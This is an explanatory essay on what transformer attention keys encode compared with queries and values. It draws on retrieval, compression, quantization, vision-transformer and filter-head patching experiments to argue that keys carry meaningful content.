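The hidden states give the clearest reason not to treat the SciFact score as evidence of missing information. Averaged over the deeper half of the layers, they scored 0.23, lower than queries or keys, yet the model computes all its queries, keys and values from them. When Zhang and colleagues instead took hidden states from the last layer and gave later tokens more weight, the score rose to 38.89. After they fine-tuned the model on about a million examples to produce embeddings, averaged hidden states scored 71.47 and averaged values 71.86. Fine-tuning may have added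 information as well as rearranging it, and they did not try it with embeddings made from keys.

The comparison may also favour values. A head computes weighted averages of values, so training presumably makes those averages informative, whereas the head compares keys one at a time and never averages them. The scores also depend on the choice of layers. The average score for values was 42.40 with the first fifth of the layers and 52.25 with a set that Zhang and colleagues selected for its results with values. Keys might do best in other layers.

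The ranking also depends on which property is tested. In another of their experiments, hidden states beat averaged values by 15 to 20 percentage points at predicting the next word. Values have a better format than keys for comparing whole sentences without training, but that doesn't mean keys carry no content.

### What keys have in common

Keys also tend to resemble each other much more than values do. Huang, Srikrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *KVCapsule*, measured this for the image tokens of vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. They averaged the cosines between tokens over 500 samples:

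| Layer | Cosine between keys | Cosine between values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that many keys are redundant while values are more specific to their tokens, which is a sensible reading for someone who wants to save memory. But the keys could still carry a lot of information about their tokens, because a high cosine can come from one large component that all keys share, like the 10 in the fruit example.

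*SageAttention* (2024), a method for computing attention at lower numerical precision, relies on just such a pattern. It describes each key as a large bias common to all tokens plus a small signal specific to the token. The method subtracts the average key $\bar k$ before rounding the numbers, which has no effect on the attention weights:

$$q \cdot (k_j - \bar k) = q \cdot k_j - q \cdot \bar k$$

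The last term is the same for every token $j$, so it cancels in the softmax. The attention weights therefore depend only on what remains, however large the common part is.

One can estimate how large the common part would have to be to explain the cosines. If all keys consist of a shared vector of length $M$ and token-specific parts of length $U$ that are at right angles to it and to each other, the cosine between two keys is

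$$\frac{M^2}{M^2 + U^2}$$

A cosine of 0.99 then means that the token-specific part is a tenth as long as the shared part. At 0.66, it is 72 percent as long. Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the smaller, token-specific part matters. When they compressed only the keys, the attention pattern had a cosine of 0.58 with the original, compared with 0.76 when they compressed only the values. The comparison is rough because they used different compression methods for the two, but one would not expect this result if the differences between keys were unimportant.

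Unlike keys, values and queries cannot share a component without affecting the head's output. *SageAttention2* (2024) points out that attention weights sum to 1, so a component shared by all values passes into the output unchanged. A component shared by all queries affects the scores because its dot product differs from key to key. *SageBwd* (2026), which extends the low-precision method to training, therefore has to add a correction when it subtracts the average query, but not when it subtracts the average key. Keys can thus share a large component without changing how the head distributes attention, which may be one reason their cosines are so much higher. Rewriting a head's queries and keys also changes their raw cosines, so the figures describe particular sets of weights.

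Language models show a similar pattern. *TriAttention* (2026) measures how closely vectors align by dividing the length of their average by their average length, so a score of 1 means they all point the same way. Before RoPE rotates them, queries and keys score above 0.95 in about 90 percent of Qwen3-8B's heads, whether the text is mathematics, code or chat. The keys in the fruit example score 0.98, yet their head still easily distinguishes fruits from tools.

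A shared component could have lowered the retrieval scores of Zhang and colleagues' averaged keys. Averaging over tokens preserves the common part in full, while the token-specific parts partly cancel. If two embeddings are $m + u_a$ and $m + u_b$, where $m$ is long and at right angles to both $u_a$ and $u_b$, their cosine is approximately

$$1 - \frac{|u_a - u_b|^2}{2\,|m|^2}$$

The cosine now ranks texts by the distance between their specific parts rather than the angle. This favours any text whose specific part is short. Suppose a search text has the specific part (2, 0), a relevant document has (4, 1) and an irrelevant one has (0.5, −0.5). Without a shared component, the relevant document has a cosine of 0.97 with the search text and the irrelevant one has 0.71. Adding a shared component of 10 to all three texts changes these cosines to 0.979 and 0.988, so the irrelevant document ranks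 higher. A trained classifier would be much less affected, since it can give the shared component no weight. One could test this explanation by subtracting the average key embedding and repeating the retrieval tasks.

Position could also have had an effect, because RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values. Zhang and colleagues define their queries and keys without the rotation, but if the vectors they averaged had already been rotated, some of the content would have cancelled out. The fastest pair of components turns by one radian per token, so averaging over a text of 100 tokens would shrink anything the keys had in common in that pair to at most 2 percent of its original size. The slowest pairs would hardly change.

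*KV-COBRA* (2026) found a related effect when compressing the KV cache: every method tested worked better before the rotation than after it. The rotation turns the same distribution of keys by a different amount at each position, so the structure that a compression method could exploit largely disappears when averaged over positions. For the same reason, a component that all keys share before the rotation is no longer shared after it. According to *TriAttention*, that component instead makes a head prefer tokens at particular distances.

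### Keys as descriptions of image patches

In image models, keys have sometimes described content better than queries or values. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and treats each patch as a token. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021) described these patches using keys from the attention layers of DINO, a 2021 model trained on unlabeled images.

In one test, researchers plotted the last-layer keys of patches from 50 pictures of animals in five categories. Keys of the same body part lay close together, even across species. In a model with the same architecture but trained on class labels, the keys grouped by species instead. If keys were arbitrary labels, neither grouping would have appeared. The contrast also shows that what keys describe depends on training as well as architecture.

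The study then compared all the vectors on two tasks. The first was to outline the objects that several images have in common, such as a car, a bus and a train. The second was to find the point in one image that corresponds to a given point in another, for example the tip of an animal's tail. Keys came first in both and values last. Later work on DINO's successor, DINOv2, reversed the order. Kim and Cho (2025), in *Similarity-Aware Selective State-Space Modeling for Semantic Correspondence*, repeated the comparison for matching points:

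| Model and task | Keys | Queries | Values | Residual vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, outlining common objects | 79.5 | 72.7 | 49.2 | 69.2 |
| DINO, matching points (layer 9) | 52.3 | 49.4 | 44.0 | 50.1 |
| DINOv2, matching points | 30.0 | 33.3 | 41.8 | 43.1 |

The set-ups differ, so only the order within each row is meaningful. *A Tale of Two Features* (2023) had already found that DINOv2 matched points best with the residual vectors of its last layer. Even for the first DINO, which vector works best depends on the task. *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) confirmed that DINO's keys separate the foreground from the background easily, but found that its values are better at distinguishing things within the background. *A Lightweight Clustering Framework for Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) contradicts the earlier result more directly, because clustering the residual vectors of foreground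 patches identified parts of objects, while clustering the keys did not.

Researchers have generally picked whichever vector worked. To find objects without labels, *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) used keys from DINOv2 but values from DeiT and OpenCLIP. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) used all three vectors in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*. They compared DINO's patches by queries, keys and values separately, and each comparison picked out objects but made different mistakes. In one picture, the keys missed part of a man, while queries and values sometimes grouped background with foreground. Averaging the three comparisons, and keeping only the heads that respond to objects, improved object discovery by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points. Keys would have had little to contribute if they held no content, or only a poorer copy of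 what values hold.

In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether keys in the newer models had declined at object discovery because they had lost the information. They first gave the models images of random noise. The last-layer keys still formed smooth patterns across the image, which could only come from the model itself. In a medium-sized version of DINOv3, 13 directions produced these patterns. On real photographs, the same 13 directions, about 2 percent of the total, accounted for 65 percent of the variance among the keys, so they dominated any comparison by cosine.

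Lin and colleagues then shrank the keys along these directions and changed nothing else. The method now located an object in 68.1 percent of a standard set of photographs, up from 42.5 percent. Shrinking the keys along 13 random directions instead gave 42.6 percent. The operation is reversible and uses no labels, so it cannot have added information about objects to the keys. When they added DINOv3's noise pattern to the keys of the original DINO, its performance fell to about the level of DINOv3.

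To find the cause, they trained two small models that differed only in whether the training objective included predicting the content of hidden patches. The noise patterns stayed strong up to the last layer in the model trained to do this, but were far weaker there in the other. Keys can therefore fail a test of closeness because of how a model was trained, even though weighting the directions differently would still recover the information. Llama-2's keys may have failed on SciFact for a similar reason, though an experiment on images cannot establish that. These comparisons also don't show that a head uses the information when it matches tokens. Showing that requires intervening on the model.

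## How many dimensions matching needs, and whether one vector can be both key and value

One can intervene by giving queries and keys fewer dimensions and seeing what the model can no longer do. Several research groups have done this to save memory, and some conclude that matching is much simpler than carrying content. *Thin Keys, Full Values* (Yao et al.) argues that a head choosing among $N$ kinds of token needs only about $\log N$ dimensions for matching, while values need the model's full width. If that is right, keys might seem too small to hold much meaning.

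### Eight labels in three dimensions

A small example shows where the logarithm comes from. Three digits that are each 1 or −1 give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different codes. Suppose the digits record whether a word names something edible, whether that thing comes from a plant, and whether the word is plural. A query for "apple" is then (1, 1, −1).

| Word | Edible | From a plant | Plural | Score for "apple" |
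|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| apples | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| egg | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| plank | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| eggs | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| planks | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| nail | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| nails | −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Each digit that agrees adds 1 to the dot product, and each that differs subtracts 1. With $m$ digits, the matching code scores $m$ and any other code scores at most $m - 2$. Each extra digit doubles the number of possible labels, so $N$ labels need only $\log_2 N$ digits. If each of the eight words appears once and the scores go into the softmax unscaled, "apple" gets 68 percent of the attention. Multiplying the query by 3 raises this to 99 percent.

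Heads may need more than exact matches, though. A query of (1, 0, 0) matches anything edible, scoring 1 for the four foods and −1 for the other words. This works only because one of the digits stands for "edible". Suppose we reassign the same eight codes so that the foods get the four whose first two digits agree. Exact lookup works as well as before, but for any query, the scores of the four foods now add up to zero, and so do the scores of the other four words. No query can therefore rank every food above every other word. To allow that, the keys would need a fourth component, such as the product of the first two digits.

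Telling $N$ items apart therefore takes fewer dimensions than expressing every relation between them. In the extreme case, a head would have to score the matching label exactly 1 and all the others exactly 0. For eight labels, the table of scores is then the identity matrix, which has rank 8, so producing it takes eight dimensions. Softmax ignores a constant added to all of a query's scores, which reduces the requirement to seven.

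The two codes also show that a few dimensions can still carry meaning. Both use three dimensions and distinguish the same eight words, but only the first lets the head search for food. A head with fewer dimensions can search for fewer categories, so it matters more what those dimensions stand for.

### The error term in the general argument

For the general case, Yao and colleagues rely on the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. It says that one can squeeze $N$ points into surprisingly few dimensions, for instance with a random matrix, while roughly preserving the distances between them. "Roughly" is a number in the lemma, the error $\varepsilon$. In a standard version, every squared distance stays within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ if the number of dimensions $m$ is at least

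$$m \ge \frac{4 \ln N}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

Keeping the error within 50 percent for 256 points takes 267 dimensions, and keeping it within 10 percent takes about 4,750. Both are more than a typical head has. *RACE* (Tenison, Alabdulkareem and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related bound for products of queries and keys, which also grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. The estimate by Yao and colleagues of 10 to 20 dimensions per head, for an $N$ in the hundreds, doesn't account for this error. If a random matrix maps two unit vectors at right angles into 20 dimensions, their dot product should be 0 but is typically around 0.22 or −0.22. An error of that size is harmless when one token matches far better than the rest, but it can easily reverse a close ranking.

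The lemma also gives little indication of how few dimensions a trained head needs, because it holds for any set of points, whereas training can keep just the directions that matter for the scores. In principle, two dimensions are enough to match any number of labels exactly, if the labels are spaced evenly around a circle and each query points in the direction of its label. But the scores are then close together, so the head needs long queries and precise keys. With 16 labels on a circle, the nearest wrong label has a cosine of 0.92 with the query, compared with 0.5 when the labels are four-digit codes. Yao and colleagues also cite a proof that the dimensions stored per token must grow at least as fast as $\log n$ for a text of $n$ tokens, but this is only a lower bound, and more dimensions may be needed.

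### Controlled experiments on small models

Yao and colleagues tested the claim on two artificial tasks, using small models with four heads per layer. In the first, the model had to copy the token eight positions earlier, so only position mattered. Models with one query and key component per head reached 100 percent accuracy. In the second, the model saw eight random pairs of symbols, drawn from 16 possible symbols, and had to give the partner of one symbol. Position didn't help because the pairs moved around. Accuracy was 65.2 percent with one component per head and 100 percent with two.

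Matching fails with one component because the score is then just one number times another, so a query can give the highest score only to the largest or smallest key, never to one in between. The same limit applies to position, so no single head in the copying task could have picked out the right token every time. The model must have combined the outputs of several heads or layers, so the result does not show that one head can select by position with one dimension.

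The result of the second task fits the logarithmic explanation and the circle explanation equally well. Yao and colleagues predicted a minimum of $\log_2 16 = 4$ components across all heads, and the model succeeded with eight and failed with four. With the circle, two components per head would in principle be enough for 16 symbols or for 1,000. Testing with more symbols would separate the two explanations by showing whether the required width grows.

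They then trained small language models and compared their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always split its probability equally among ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10. On WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, eight components per head did as well as 32. They inferred from this width that heads distinguish about $2^8 = 256$ patterns. They later listed language as a case in which $\log_2 256 = 8$ predicts the right width, which is circular because the 256 came from the width.

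The WikiText-2 models were also overfitting, as the paper acknowledges, which can hide the cost of removing capacity. On WikiText-103, which is about 50 times larger, every cut raised perplexity:

| Query and key width | Model with 10 million parameters | Model with 125 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Half | +2.1% | +0.7% |
| A quarter | +4.3% | +4.3% |
| An eighth | +7.6% | +7.2% |
| A sixteenth | not tested | +11.0% |

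The 0.7 percent comes from a separate comparison, which used different held-out text. The full width is 32 components per head in the smaller model and 64 in the larger one. With only eight components per head, prediction is 4.3 percent worse in the smaller model and 7.2 percent worse in the larger, so the larger model seems to use more components. If language required a fixed number of categories, eight components should be about equally adequate in both. Even so, these declines are modest, and a model that matches with four components per head still predicts text fairly well.

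### How many dimensions trained keys use

Interest in low-dimensional keys began with an earlier measurement on full-sized models. *Loki* (Singhania, Singh and colleagues, 2024) collected the keys of 11 language models on three sets of English text and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which each head's keys varied most. In models with 128 components per key, about 80 directions accounted for 90 percent of the variance on average. Queries were also low-dimensional, while values used nearly their full width. In most models, keys in the early layers used fewer directions than keys in the later ones, but most layers also had some heads whose keys spread over many directions.

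Eighty is well below 128 but far more than the logarithm of a few hundred. The directions in which keys vary most also may not be the ones that matter most for matching. Take four keys, (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1), and the query (0.1, 2). The first component has 90 percent of the keys' variance. The scores are 2.3, 1.7, −1.7 and −2.3, and nearly all of their variation comes from the second component. Keeping only the first component would give scores of 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.3, which lose the distinction the head relies on, between the first two keys and the last two.

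Lesens, Rakhshan and Rabusseau (2025) prove in *KQ-SVD* that choosing directions from the keys alone never approximates the scores better than choosing them from the keys and queries together. If the keys are the rows of a matrix $K$ and the queries are the rows of $Q$, then $KQ^\top$ is the table of all unscaled scores. The best approximation of this table with $R$ dimensions keeps its $R$ largest singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes to the table. Choosing the $R$ directions from the keys alone gives an equally small error only if the main directions of the keys also produce the main patterns in the scores.

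In tests on two Llama 2 models, Llama 3 8B, and Mistral-7B, the method that used only the keys reproduced them best but reproduced the scores worst. A rival method used queries and keys together. Lesens and colleagues found that this method did worse when they multiplied all keys by a constant and divided all queries by the same constant, even though this does not change the model's behaviour. With a constant of 10, it did hardly better than the keys-only method.

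The count of 80 has the same weakness. Even with RoPE, scaling up one pair of key components and scaling down the matching query components by the same factor leaves every score unchanged. With a large enough factor, that pair would hold almost all the variance, and the keys would appear to be two-dimensional. The number of dimensions that matching needs is therefore a property of the scores, or of the QK matrix behind them.

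Singhania and colleagues also tested how well a few dimensions can rank tokens. Their method estimates the scores from the leading directions, keeps the quarter of tokens with the highest estimates, and recomputes the scores of those tokens with all dimensions. For Llama 3 8B, using a quarter of the dimensions for the estimate instead of half raised perplexity only from 5.59 to 5.66. But accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 58.3 to 44.5 percent, compared with 62.2 percent for the unmodified model. Most tokens in ordinary text are predictable enough without precise matching, so perplexity, which averages over all tokens, can hide serious errors on the tokens that need it.

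### Training and compressing models with thin keys

The best evidence that matching can work with fewer dimensions comes from training a model with fewer from the start. Yao and colleagues trained two models with the Llama 7B architecture on 20 billion tokens, one with the usual 128 query and key components per head and the other with 32. The 32-component model reached a perplexity of 9.2, compared with 9.3 for the standard model, had 12 percent fewer parameters and trained 8 percent faster. Both were trained on only about three tokens per parameter, and Yao and colleagues warn that the 32-component model may do modestly worse than the standard one with longer training, as happened with the small models.

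This result is strong evidence that standard heads have more query and key components than they need, at least for predicting text after a training run of this length. It is much weaker evidence about whether those components carry meaning. In a key with 32 components, the signs alone can form about 4.3 billion patterns. At 4 bits per component, the key holds 128 bits, and 17 bits are enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of 100,000. A thin key therefore has plenty of room for a word's category, grammatical role and topic, but this doesn't show that it stores them.

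Compressing a trained model is a harder test, because its other parts have adapted to the full keys. In GPT-2, approximating the key matrices at a quarter of their rank raised perplexity by 26 percent, while doing the same to the query matrices raised it by 181 percent. Yao and colleagues conclude that keys are more compressible than queries. But both approximations affect the model only by changing the same QK matrices, so the gap reflects which parts of those matrices each one damaged and doesn't show that queries contain more information.

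In Mistral-7B, cutting the keys by 75 percent raised perplexity by 17.1 percent. Yao and colleagues then trained the query and key matrices for a while on Wikipedia text and gave an uncompressed copy the same training. The compressed model ended up only 2.0 percent behind, at 6.03 against 5.91. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren, the outcome depended heavily on the extra training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

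| Extra training | Full keys | Keys cut by 75% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 16.5 |
| Wikipedia text | 29.9 | 25.8 |
| GSM8K practice problems | 53.7 | 51 to 52 |

Yao and colleagues take the last row to mean that the lower scores came from the training data, not from a basic limit of compression. That is plausible, since the thin keys evidently can support this kind of reasoning. But the compressed model may also have lost some of its general ability to match, and then learned from practice on one kind of problem to use its remaining dimensions for that kind. Its results on other mathematics tests after this practice were mixed. It scored 12.4 percent on one set of algebra problems, compared with 14.2 percent for the full model, but did slightly better than the full model on another test.

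Tenison and colleagues got much worse results with thin keys. They halved the width of queries and keys in three models, left the values whole, and measured perplexity:

| Model | Uncompressed | Thin keys | PALU | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.4 | 84.8 | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 11.6 | 40.6 | 11.9 | 13.0 |

They gave RACE, their own method, the advantage of recovery training on about a million tokens. They report none for thin keys, which Yao and colleagues usually follow with fine-tuning. But the missing training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Yao and colleagues measured a rise of only 1.7 percent when they halved Mistral-7B's keys without fine-tuning. The number of stored components cannot be the problem either, because PALU, an older method, stores equally small keys and does well, also without any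 reported recovery training.

RoPE is a more likely cause. The thin-key method moves one factor of the key matrix into the query matrix, and with RoPE this changes the scores unless the factor commutes with the rotation. PALU avoids this by rebuilding the full key before rotating it, and RACE by keeping or dropping whole pairs of components. Tenison and colleagues prove that this is the only way to select components without disturbing the rotation. But they describe their versions of the competing methods as compatible with RoPE, so other differences may have contributed.

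Their data also allow a direct test of whether keys can spare more than values. One can save a quarter of the KV cache by trimming both keys and values by a quarter, or by halving the keys alone. If keys were far more dispensable, halving them should clearly be better. The table shows average accuracy on 15 tasks, in percent:

| Model | PALU, both trimmed | PALU, keys halved | RACE, both trimmed | RACE, keys halved |
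|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 60.1 | 62.8 | 60.7 | 57.7 |

With PALU, halving the keys is better for two models and makes almost no difference for the third. With RACE, it is worse for two models. PALU stores less about each token but still compares queries and keys at full width, whereas RACE compares them in fewer dimensions. This suggests that the information in a key fits into few numbers, but that matching works better when keys are compared in more dimensions after the RoPE rotation. Singhania and colleagues similarly found that, in most models, keys spread over more dimensions after RoPE than before it.

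Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *KV-Latent*, found a clearer difference. They shrank keys and values separately in Llama 3 8B, starting from 128 components each, and then trained the model further. The figures are the logarithm of perplexity:

| Components left | Only keys shrunk | Only values shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.47 | 2.80 |
| 32 | 2.67 | 2.91 |
| 16 | 2.83 | 3.01 |

Cutting keys to an eighth of their size hurt the model about as much as cutting values to half of theirs. Shi and colleagues conclude that keys carry less essential information than values. But the model got steadily worse as the keys shrank, so the removed components did contribute to its performance.

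### Why keys need more precision

The order reverses when engineers save memory by rounding numbers instead of removing components. *Quantize What Counts* (Hariri, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that models with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values kept up to 98.3 percent of the accuracy they had with 4 bits for both. It recommends giving keys the larger share of a fixed amount of memory. *D-Quant* (2026) also finds keys more sensitive and gives them a larger share.

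*D-Quant* attributes this to the softmax. A rounding error in a key changes a score, which the softmax exponentiates, so an error that raises a score by 1 multiplies that token's weight relative to the others by about 2.7. An error in a value enters after the softmax, so the head multiplies it by a weight of at most 1, and the errors of many tokens partly cancel when the head adds them up.

Hariri and colleagues offer a different reason. They show that key matrices systematically have larger norms (a measure of the overall size of their entries) than value matrices, and infer that keys have a higher "information density". This inference is doubtful, because one can enlarge a head's keys and shrink its queries by the same factor without changing any score. The rounding errors in the keys also grow, but the smaller queries cancel the effect on the scores. The norm of the key matrix alone therefore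 does not determine how much information the keys contain or how precisely one must store them.

Still, the need for precision is hard to reconcile with the idea that a key is a simple code. A code made of 1s and −1s needs only one bit per component. If two bits are often too few, heads probably depend on the sizes of the components as well as their signs, as they would if they used graded similarity or packed many labels into few dimensions. Part of the effect may come from the large component that many keys share, which widens the range that the rounding has to cover. Comparing keys and values after subtracting the average key would show how much of the difference remains.

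### One vector as key and value

If matching and content really needed different kinds of vector, a model that used one vector for both should do badly. In principle, nothing prevents it. The earlier example of a head that finds a fruit and copies its grammatical number used separate keys and values, but a single vector with two components is enough. The first is 2 for fruits and −2 for tools, and the second is 1 for singular and −1 for plural:

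| Token | Key and value | Score for the query (1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (2, 1) | 3 |
| pears | (2, −1) | 3 |
| hammer | (−2, 1) | −3 |
| saws | (−2, −1) | −3 |

In the list "saws, hammer, apple", the head again puts 99.5 percent of its attention on "apple". The weighted sum is about (1.98, 0.995), and an output matrix that reads only the second component passes on "singular". The query matches only on fruit, while the output matrix uses only number, so the matrices that read the vector still keep matching separate from content. The single vector needs room for everything that either job requires. RoPE rotates keys but not values, so the two can be identical only before the rotation.

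The translation model of Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio already worked with one annotation per word for both purposes in 2014. A modern relative is multi-head latent attention, the design used in DeepSeek-V2. For each token it computes one compressed vector $c_j$, from which every head derives its key and its value:

$$k_j = U_K\, c_j, \qquad v_j = U_V\, c_j$$

The model never has to build these keys and values, because it can move both matrices:

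$$q_i \cdot (U_K c_j) = (U_K^\top q_i) \cdot c_j, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij}\, U_V c_j = U_V \sum_j a_{ij}\, c_j$$

On the left, the head compares an adjusted query directly with $c_j$. On the right, it takes a weighted sum of the same vectors $c_j$. The stored vector therefore serves as both key and value, except that position has a separate key. For each token in each layer, DeepSeek-V2 stores 512 shared components and another 64 for the positional key.

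Yao and colleagues trained this design alongside others at 125 million parameters. They also included grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key and one value:

| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values, full width | 1,536 | 23.07 |
| Keys at half width | 1,152 | 23.22 |
| Keys at a quarter of the width | 960 | 24.09 |
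| Shared source with 768 components | 768 | 23.11 |
| Shared source with 512 components | 512 | 23.23 |
| Grouped-query attention, 4 key-value heads | 512 | 23.32 |

Computing keys and values from a shared 512-component vector raised perplexity by 0.7 percent and saved two thirds of the memory. Quarter-width keys raised perplexity by 4.4 percent and saved much less memory. The paper gives only one result per design, so differences of a tenth are too small to interpret. But sharing the vector clearly did no serious harm, so models do not need to store separate vectors for finding a token and for carrying its content.

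Yao and colleagues see this design as further support for thin keys. They divide DeepSeek-V2's 512 shared components by its 128 heads and get an "effective" key dimension of 4 per head. But each head can read all 512 components through its own $U_K$, and its keys can vary in up to 128 directions, as in an ordinary 128-dimensional head.

Each head in this design still has its own $U_K$ and $U_V$, so the experiment does not show that a head could do without separate matrices for keys and values. Separate keys and values can also help, as they did in the memory network that answered questions about films, although its designers chose the keys by hand. In latent attention, the model learns what to put into $c_j$, and training shapes that one vector both for matching and for supplying the token's content.

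## Attention heads that search a list by meaning

A query taken from one text can find items of the same kind in another, which would not be possible if queries and keys were arbitrary labels. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. They took queries from a prompt that asks a language model to find a fruit in a list, and inserted them into a prompt that asks for a vehicle in a different list. The model usually picked the fruit from the new list. The researchers call the attention heads responsible "filter heads", after the programming function that keeps the items in a collection that meet a condition.

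### Moving a query from one list to another

A typical prompt lists "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", asks for the fruit among these options, and ends with "Answer:". Llama-70B, the version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, gets 99 percent of such questions right. To find out what a head's query contributes, the researchers run the model three times:

1. The model reads "Cherry, Knife, Pants, Ambulance" and a request to find the fruit. The researchers record the head's query at the last token, the colon after "Answer", before RoPE rotates it.
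2. The model reads "Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter, Phone" and a request to find the vehicle. The head attends to "Scooter".
3. The model reads the second prompt again, but the researchers replace the head's query at the colon with the recorded one. The head now attends to "Peach".

The head can't be repeating an earlier answer, because "Cherry" is not in the second list and "Peach" is not in the first. The researchers change only the query, which affects the head's output only through the scores, so the shift from "Scooter" to "Peach" must come from comparing the new query with the items' keys. Because the result depends only on the scores, it would hold under any rewriting of the head's queries and keys that leaves the scores unchanged.

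Replacing the query of a single head is often not enough to change the model's answer, because other heads are still searching for a vehicle. Sen Sharma and colleagues looked for a set of heads that could change the answer together. Using 1,024 examples, they trained an on-off switch for each head that decided whether to replace its query. The training favored switches that made the predicted item more likely and the other items less likely, and it penalized each additional head. It selected 79 heads, fewer than 2 percent of the model's total, mostly in the middle layers. These heads attended to the matching items, even though the training didn't take into account where heads attend.

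The researchers then replaced the queries of all 79 heads at the last two tokens. They counted a success if the model gave the predicted item a higher probability than any other item in the list. With questions about types of object, this happened in 86.3 percent of 512 examples, and it never happened with 79 random heads. They then tried the same 79 heads on other kinds of question:

| Question about | Example | Success | Success with a reminder |
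|---|---|---|---|
| Type of object | Which is a fruit? | 86.3% | |
| Profession | Who is an actor? | 83.6% | |
| Location of a landmark | Which is in Peru? | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| Nationality | Who is from China? | 50.4% | 62.5% |
| Rhyme | Which word rhymes with "glue"? | 4.1% | |

The reminder was a line before the list, such as "Recall the nationality of these people". It probably helped because a key can contain only what is already in the token's residual vector. If the vector for Jet Li's name does not yet encode that he is from China, the key cannot match a query about nationality.

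The test used only questions that the model answered correctly, so the failure with rhymes means that the model must find them in some other way. Moving these heads' queries transfers requests about meaning, but not every kind of request.

Smaller models and a different model family gave similar results. For types of object, the success rate was 82.4 percent in Gemma-27B, 85.6 percent in Gemma-9B and 82.6 percent in Llama-8B, each with its own set of heads.

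### What the moved query contains

A query from the first prompt might represent "cherry" instead of "fruit" and match "Peach" better than "Scooter" because cherries and peaches are similar. That would still be matching by meaning, but the query would hold an example instead of a category. To rule this out, Sen Sharma and colleagues took queries from prompts that asked for a fruit when the list contained none. These queries still made the model choose the fruit in the second list in 410 of 512 cases (80 percent).

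The queries also work across languages. In Gemma-27B, the researchers moved queries between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, and every combination succeeded in 76 to 85 percent of cases. Queries from English prompts worked in 85 percent of Thai prompts, so the match can't depend on spelling.

Adding two queries produces a search for either category. This follows from the dot product if the queries are suitable:

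$$(q_{\text{fruit}} + q_{\text{vehicle}}) \cdot k = q_{\text{fruit}} \cdot k + q_{\text{vehicle}} \cdot k$$

Suppose the fruit query gives fruits a score of 4 and everything else 0, and the vehicle query does the same for vehicles. Their sum gives 4 to both fruits and vehicles, and 0 to a hammer. The sum would not work if each query gave −4 to the other category, because fruits and vehicles would then score 0, the same as the hammer. In the experiment, the second prompt was a request for a third category, and its list had exactly one item that was a fruit or a vehicle. The model chose this item in 334 of 512 cases, or 65 percent.

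The queries encode more than the category. When the replacement failed, the model sometimes chose the item at the same position in the list as the answer to the first prompt. Filter heads are spread over many layers, so earlier heads may have already found that answer and added its position to the residual stream before a later head computes its query. The researchers reduced this effect by averaging the queries from several versions of the first prompt, with the answer in a different position each time. This raised the success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the percentages in the table include the improvement.

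Sen Sharma and colleagues ran a more selective experiment that replaced only part of what a query contributes. A QK matrix is a sum of independent patterns, each of which compares one direction in the searching token's residual vector with one direction in the other token's. The researchers trained switches to select among these patterns, leaving RoPE out of the calculation. Changing only the selected patterns in the filter heads succeeded in 76.6 percent of cases for objects and 75.2 percent for professions, so the request uses only part of a head's capacity for matching.

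### Swapping the keys of two items

Moving a query shows that it specifies a category. To test the keys directly, the researchers ran a second experiment. They again inserted the fruit query into the vehicle prompt, so that the heads attended to "Peach". They then swapped the keys of "Peach" and another item that fitted neither request, such as "Watch", without moving the values. The heads now attended to "Watch", and the model answered with such an item in 432 of 552 cases (78 percent).

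| | Key at "Peach" | Key at "Watch" | Model's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit query inserted | from "Peach" | from "Watch" | Peach |
| Keys also swapped | from "Watch" | from "Peach" | Watch |

The keys thus determine which item matches, while the answer depends on the item at the matching position. This fits the weak form of the search-key view but contradicts the strong form.

The result is more telling because the list comes before the question. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the model computed the key of "Peach" before it had read what it would need to find. That key had to match a question about fruit well and a question about vehicles poorly. A serial number could not do this, because nothing in the later question would indicate which number to look for.

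The researchers used only single-token items, so the result may not apply directly to an item like "slow cooker", whose meaning could be spread over the keys of several tokens. They also swapped whole keys, so the experiment doesn't show which part of a key mattered. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, later located directions for such categories in the filter heads of two smaller models.

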